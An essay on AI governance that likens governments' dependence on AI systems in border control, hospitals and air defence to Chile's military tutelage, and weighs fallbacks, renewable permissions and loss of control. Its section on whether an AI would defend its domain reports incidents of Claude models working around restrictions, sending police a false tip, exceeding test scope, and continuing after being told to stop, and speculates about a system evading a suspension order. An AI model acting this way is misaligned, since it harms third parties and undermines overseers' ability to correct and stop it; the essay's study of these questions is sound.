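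Administrative law also depends on courts, which usually act after the event and rely on others to carry out their orders. If a judge found the border system unlawful, stopping it would still leave 70,000 people in the terminals. American courts leave some unlawful rules in force while the agency corrects them, because cancelling them would be too disruptive. The judge would face the same trade-off as the minister, so court review cannot replace a fallback. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says that administrative law fits many problems of AI governance poorly.

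### Expiry dates and compulsory renewal

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that no responsible official could authorise an unpredictable AI agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke it. They propose registering each agent to a legally responsible person and checking its authority every time it acts. Revocation still requires somebody to decide to stop the system, whereas a permission with an expiry date ends unless an official renews it. Expiry dates would suit pre-authorisation especially well, since permissions given in advance can easily outlast the officials who gave them.

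Normally a minister has to sign an order to stop an AI system, and she can avoid responsibility by doing nothing. If the system's permission has an expiry date, she has to sign to keep it running past that date, and her name will be on that decision if a known fault later causes harm.

It does not change the cost of stopping, so if an interruption would cost £2 billion, she will sign. Britain's Parliament has to renew the law on military discipline every five years, and it always does, because nobody would risk having an army without such a law. The renewal at least guarantees a debate, and it sometimes leads to amendments.

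Renewal would be a more meaningful check if it depended on evidence. The law could let the permission lapse unless the agency had run the function without the system in the past year and published the results. A major update to the model could also end the permission early.

A minister should decide whether to renew a permission at least a year before it expires. If replacing a supplier takes seven months, a minister who decides one month before the expiry date has no real alternative to renewal. The law would also have to allow a short emergency extension, in case a permission ran out in the middle of an attack. It should allow only one, because otherwise agencies would probably come to rely on extensions and stop preparing for the test.

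### The cost of a fallback

The usual objection to keeping workers involved is that it costs too much. When the risk of losing skills came up in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a hospital administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Similarly, in a mathematical model by Singh and colleagues, keeping a worker involved when AI outperforms them lowers output now and brings benefits only later. A competitor may also hire the worker away, so the firm can't be sure of benefiting from the worker's skill.

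Managers may let skills decline without appearing to make a mistake, because their accounts record the savings on wages but not the lost skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the "augmentation trap", a term from the researchers Caosun and Aral, to whole organisations. In this trap, a decision-maker with a short horizon relies on AI in a way that leaves others worse off in the long run. Ministers also have short horizons, and the official who saves money on the human fallback will seldom be the one who needs it.

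The switch-off rule gives a rough estimate of a fallback's value. The figures below use the same £10 billion harm and two interruption costs, with an assumed frequency for each event.

| Event | How often | Saving each time | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspected fault with a 5% chance of harm | Every 10 years | £300 million | £30 million |
| A suspected fault with a 50% chance of harm | Every 40 years | £1.8 billion | £45 million |
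| The system breaks down by itself | Every 20 years | £1.8 billion | £90 million |

In the first row, the official pays £200 million to avoid an expected loss of £500 million. In the other two rows, the service stops with or without a fallback, but the fallback makes the stoppage £1.8 billion cheaper. On these assumptions, a fallback that costs £100 million a year is worth having only because systems sometimes break down, since the two suspected faults together would justify just £75 million. An official who wants more control over an AI system may do better to ask for protection against breakdowns, which is easier to defend in a budget.

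Competition strengthens the objection, though perhaps less than it seems to. If a service works by hand one day in thirty and gets half as much done that day, it loses less than 2% of its output. Within one country, a regulator can require every bank or grid operator to do this, so that none loses business by preparing. Nobody can require it of a foreign rival, but a rival that knows a country has no fallback also knows that disabling a single system would stop the whole service.

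The objection is hardest to answer when people working by hand would do so badly that no government under attack would let them try. Suppose an automatic air defence system stops nine missiles in ten and a well-trained crew without it stops one. With more practice the crew might stop two, but a government whose cities were under fire would still leave the system on. It would have had more choice before the war, when it was deciding whether to build the system and what the system would be allowed to shoot at.

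## How far the comparison with military tutelage holds

A minister who leaves a faulty system running because she can't accept the interruption is in much the same position as President Aylwin's government when it gave way to Pinochet in December 1990. The resemblance may be superficial, though, because the Chilean army kept its domains by means that software may lack. A minister who responds to the system as she would to a military leader could therefore choose the wrong remedy.

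### Five things that keep a domain reserved

Armed forces usually keep a reserved domain because officers share an interest in it and have a doctrine that justifies it. They can also make a credible threat, they control much of the information civilians need, and civilians cannot easily dismiss them.

| | Chile's armed forces | AI systems | Agencies and companies that run them |
|---|---|---|---|
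| Shared interest | Budgets, promotions and protection from prosecution | No clear evidence of one, but copies of one model may act alike | Budgets and contracts, though companies compete |
| Doctrine | The army guarantees the institutional order | None that permits overruling officials | Only the system is fast or accurate enough |
| Credible threat | Soldiers called to barracks | Disruption that nobody chooses | Warnings to ministers, or a withdrawn product |
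| Control of information | Military intelligence | Scores and displays that officials cannot check | Choice of which figures reach the minister |
| Immunity from dismissal | In law, until 2005 | None in law, but replacement may cost too much | Little for an agency head, some months for a supplier |

The comparison holds best for control of information. Aylwin's ministers could not tell whether a coup was coming, just as the border minister could not tell whether the forty people her system refused were dangerous. With an AI system, though, officials can be uninformed even when nothing is withheld from them, because a risk score may be the only evidence there is.

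The doctrines are less alike. Under Article 90 of Chile's 1980 constitution, the armed forces guaranteed the institutional order of the republic, so an officer who obstructed civilians could describe it as his duty. An agency that runs an AI system claims only that nothing else can do the job. Ministers will find that harder to answer because it is often true. In 1991, for example, no politician could plausibly have argued that Patriot crews had time to approve every step against an incoming Scud.

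AI companies lack an army's solidarity. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Claude, whereas Chile's President Aylwin had no other army to turn to. When forty hospitals disconnect their servers in the same minute, identical software reacting to the same warning is enough to explain it, though the copies of the model may seem to share a purpose.

The two cases differ most in the kind of threat the government faces. Pinochet made his threat deliberately, so he could increase it, bluff or trade it for something, and civilians could bargain with his envoy. With automated border gates, the threat is the queues that would form if the gates stopped, which nobody intends and a minister can't bargain away. She can estimate the size of those queues and prepare to reduce them without provoking retaliation, whereas Aylwin might have brought on the coup he feared if he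 had started to build a rival force. Training 350 reserve officers for the border would risk little more than a complaint from the supplier and an argument about money.

Dismissal also works differently for AI systems. Aylwin had no legal power to remove Pinochet as army commander, although another general could have taken over the next day. A minister can remove a model without a hearing but may have nothing to replace it with.

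### Feaver's principals and agents

A theory from *Armed Servants*, a 2003 book by the Duke University political scientist Peter Feaver, makes these differences more exact. Feaver treats elected civilians as a principal and the armed forces as their agent, much as economists treat an employer and an employee. The agent knows more about the work than the principal and may want something different. In Feaver's terms, officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences. Shirking can take a lot of effort. An officer might exaggerate the cost of a plan he dislikes, leak the plan to a newspaper, or carry it out as slowly as possible.

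In a simplified version of the theory, an officer shirks when

gain from getting his way > chance civilians notice × chance they punish him × cost of the punishment

Suppose an officer gains 10 from getting his way and loses 50 if he is punished. If civilians have a 60% chance of noticing disobedience and a 50% chance of punishing it when they do, his expected punishment is 15 and he obeys. If the chance of punishment falls to 20%, his expected punishment is 6 and he disobeys, even though civilians watch him as closely as before. Feaver used this reasoning to explain part of the friction between officers and civilians under President Clinton, who looked too weak on military matters to punish anyone.

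Pinochet's case is extreme in that the government could hardly fail to notice when he called the army to barracks, but there was almost no chance he would be punished. With an AI system, the problem is usually the reverse. A minister can have a model retrained or replaced, and no law protects it, but she may never notice that anything is wrong.

Punishment also has to matter to the agent, and it is unclear whether retraining deters a model. Retraining changes the model directly, which could be better than deterrence because it does not depend on the model's expectations, but it corrects only the faults that somebody has found. Companies and agency heads, by contrast, have money and careers to lose, and Anthropic's competitors probably took notice of how the Pentagon treated it.

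The theory explains less about agents that follow their instructions. Each of the forty hospitals' agents stayed within its limits, so in Feaver's terms they all "worked", but together they made a decision that belonged to the health minister. Monitoring for disobedience would not have caught this, and someone had to notice that the instructions were inadequate.

Feaver also insists that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". A general who knows more about a war than the president must still carry out a lawful decision he thinks foolish. By the same principle, elected civilians may remove the border system even if its risk scores are accurate. In practice, though, using this right becomes riskier as the machine improves, and a minister who switches off an automatic air defence during an attack may lose a city.

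### Losing power to something that wants nothing

Some readers will object that a tool has no will and therefore cannot hold a veto, just as a flooded road can stop a minister from reaching parliament without overruling her.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, provide the best reply. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it, because enough disruption will do. They also list what control requires, and the border minister lacked something different in each version of her story:

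- **Sensing.** She needed to know what was happening, but her only evidence was the system's own scores.
- **Capacity to respond.** This includes reacting in time, and on the Friday night her order came too late.
- **The ability to reset goals.** After the gates went off, her officers still used risk categories copied from the system's past results.

This shows that the minister's loss is real even if her power wasn't taken deliberately. But the objection is partly right. A general who holds a veto can give it up, while a minister who has lost power to a queue can recover it only by changing the conditions that produce the queue. "Veto" is therefore a convenient name for her position, and we can infer little about the machine from it.

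Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to a person or group and to a level. A health minister might lose control of one night's ambulances and still control the hospital budget, the appointment of managers and the rules for the next attack. Losing the ambulances for a night would hardly make health policy a reserved domain. The comparison with Chile fits when she loses control at the level where she sets policy, for example if she can no longer change the rules that closed the hospitals.

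### The people behind the system

Another objection is that a veto exists, but a person always holds it. Most of the cases support this. Commanders choose how many seconds a reviewer spends on a target, central bankers would design an emergency lending facility, and engineers decided how Patriot should define an anti-radiation missile. Blaming AI for their decisions would let them avoid responsibility.

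A minister can test this by asking whether replacing the person would remove the obstacle. If the obstacle is the army's commander, appointing a more cooperative one may remove it. But if she replaces the head of the border service with someone who shares her view of the system, the new head would face 100,000 arrivals on the first morning with 150 trained officers. The new head would probably give her the same advice as the old one, because the veto doesn't depend on who holds the post.

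Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that none of them has much power to hand back. Several failures led to the shootdown of the British Tornado. An inquiry could name the people responsible for each, but none of them controlled air defence policy. The objection is right about who should answer for a decision, but less reliable about who could reverse it. Ministers should question the people responsible, and can often find someone to question, but dismissing that person may not change anything.

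### Slow institutions

A third objection is that governments will have years to find out what they are delegating, because AI will be adopted slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect advanced AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than the technology will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind invention. The slow repair of old hospital equipment and the caution of grid operators, who use AI mainly for forecasts, support this view.

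By contrast, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 3 December 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and as being adopted faster than its risks can be guarded against. This description fits some sectors better than others. Texas's grid operator could still return to its older forecasting methods, but after using Claude in Maven for only about fifteen months, the Pentagon decided it could not remove the model immediately.

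Slow organisations are also slow to prepare for the loss of a system. A hospital might take a year to install software and cut the night shift, but could take three to rebuild it. An institution can also lose control without advanced AI. Patriot followed fixed rules, and the army still relaxed its restriction on the automatic mode within about seven years.

Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions need serious reform, and they do not recommend waiting. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Deciding how many innocent travellers to stop is also open-ended, and it is a political question. An agency might buy a system because it is excellent at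 matching faces, and then let it settle that question too.

Their argument therefore weakens any forecast that governments will lose whole policy areas within a year or two. It is less reassuring about single functions where an attacker or competitor sets the pace, since a hospital under attack cannot wait for its institutions to adapt.

### When a government no longer needs its staff

In Chile, officers had power over elected officials partly because the government needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the need for people has also done a great deal of good, and that AI could end that need without any machine seizing power.

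Kulveit and colleagues think a government's dependence on its citizens may give them even more control over it than elections do, though less visibly. States have needed people to pay taxes, work in offices and fight, so they have had reasons to educate them, listen to them and avoid driving them to revolt. If a government harms its own soldiers' families, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officials can also refuse an order or use their discretion to soften a harsh rule.

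In Chile, too, Pinochet needed his colleagues' cooperation to ignore the result of the 1988 plebiscite, and he did not have it. On the night of the vote, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that Pinochet seemed to have lost, before the government had admitted it. By his own account, Matthei then refused to sign a decree that would have given Pinochet emergency powers.

AI could make such cooperation unnecessary. If AI does most of the work, taxes will come mainly from the profits of AI systems, and a government will have less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled or productive. It would not need to persuade automated police and military units, which could predict and stop protests. Fewer human officials would interpret the law. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can take less notice of their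 citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

They note that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build up independent power or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to governments. This complicates the comparison with military tutelage. A president with an automated army would have little to fear from another Pinochet, but she would also have nobody like Matthei to stop her if she lost an election and refused to leave. Because a government cannot act without its officers, they can block its lawful orders as well as refuse its unlawful ones. Automation could therefore free elected officials from both military tutelage and accountability to voters.

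This argument is weakest in linking the need for people to treating them well. The Soviet Union needed nearly everyone's labour and an enormous army, yet it was not responsive to its people. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions predate the oil. Political scientists disagree about whether resource wealth makes countries more authoritarian. In a long-run study published in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing reliance on oil and minerals generally did not, while Michael Ross finds that oil has had this effect since the 1970s. Even schooling is a doubtful example. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on it, found that governments often expanded primary schools after civil wars to teach children obedience.

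These examples show that a government's dependence on people does not guarantee good government, and that a country can stay well governed with less of that dependence, but not that a democracy would survive with almost none. Norway still uses its oil money to pay human police officers, civil servants and judges, any of whom could refuse to help a government that cancelled an election. The argument is best read as a warning about one safeguard among several, and as a reason to be careful about automating the jobs of people who would have to carry out an illegal order.

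### Would an AI system defend its domain?

All of this assumes that governments can control their AI systems. To defend a domain as the Chilean army did, a system would have to recognise that officials were trying to limit it and act to stop them each time they tried.

Models have ignored limits in some recent incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes actions that Claude took on other organisations' websites and systems, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a Claude model sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged that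 the known cases had minimal impact, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a more serious result from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute was testing the model without its usual cyber safeguards, and had asked it to break into a simulated network and deliberately given it internet access. A government agency would presumably use more safeguards, though a military one might choose to remove some.

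None of this amounts to defending a domain. In a September assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models had kept trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout, and had sometimes tried to stop the task. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with others or hide the evidence. Pinochet's officers, by contrast, acted together to protect a domain that belonged to them.

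Persistence could still become a problem in a public service. Suppose an agency tells an AI system to keep the border gates working and to deal with anything that interrupts them. An order to suspend the gates is an interruption, and a system that tends to work around obstacles might work around it, even without any wish to keep its position. This is speculation, because none of these incidents involved an official trying to suspend a system that ran a public service. An agency could easily test for this in an exercise before the system went live.

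The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a case that looks more like an officer acting on principle. In a scenario that Anthropic's researchers built, the company was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, and continued after a fictional version of the chief executive told it to stop. Many people would approve, but an assistant that overrules its superiors for a good reason might also do so for a bad one, and Chile's officers thought they had good reasons too. The Bureau notes that researchers build such scenarios deliberately, which leaves doubt about what they prove.

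The developers say they want the opposite of a doctrine of military tutelage. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its general-access models, tells Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, because a current model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Claude may object to an instruction but should not resist correction through deception or sabotage. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, likewise says its models should serve people while remaining subject to human oversight.

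A document of this kind records what a developer is aiming for, which may differ from how its models behave. Article 90 made Chile's armed forces guarantors of the institutional order and also called them "essentially obedient and non-deliberating", yet ten years later they alarmed the government from their barracks. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how models behave, but they come from short tasks, often with unusual permissions, so they are weak evidence of how a system would behave after running a service for years.

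The documents and incidents leave open whose oversight a model would accept. The developer sets the outer limits, and the customer gives instructions within them. For a border system the customer is the agency, so a model that obeyed everyone it was trained to obey might never receive an instruction from the minister. Such a model would suit an agency that wanted to keep its domain. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so it may not apply to one built for the armed forces, and it does not apply to a Patriot battery or a relay on the grid.

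### Which remedies carry over

The comparison with Chile is most useful for recognising the problem. The signs to look for are orders that officials stop giving, information they cannot check, and legal powers that nobody dares to use. All three can appear even if an AI system has no interests of its own.

The comparison with military tutelage is a poor guide to what happens next. Chile's civilians had some reason to be patient, because Pinochet was 74 when Aylwin took office and younger officers had less to fear from inquiries into his rule. A government that waits for its reliance on an AI system to fade will probably become more reliant on it. Chile removed its commanders' protection from dismissal by changing the constitution, but a law granting the power to switch off an AI system would not help a minister who already has that power.

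Comparing an AI system to a hostile general could also mislead ministers into watching the system for signs of ambition while an agency or a supplier gains influence through contracts, settings and advice. The ordinary methods of civilian control are still worth using on agencies and suppliers. A minister can appoint the agency's head, question its evidence and pay a second supplier. She also needs a way to do without the AI system, and unlike Aylwin she can prepare one openly.
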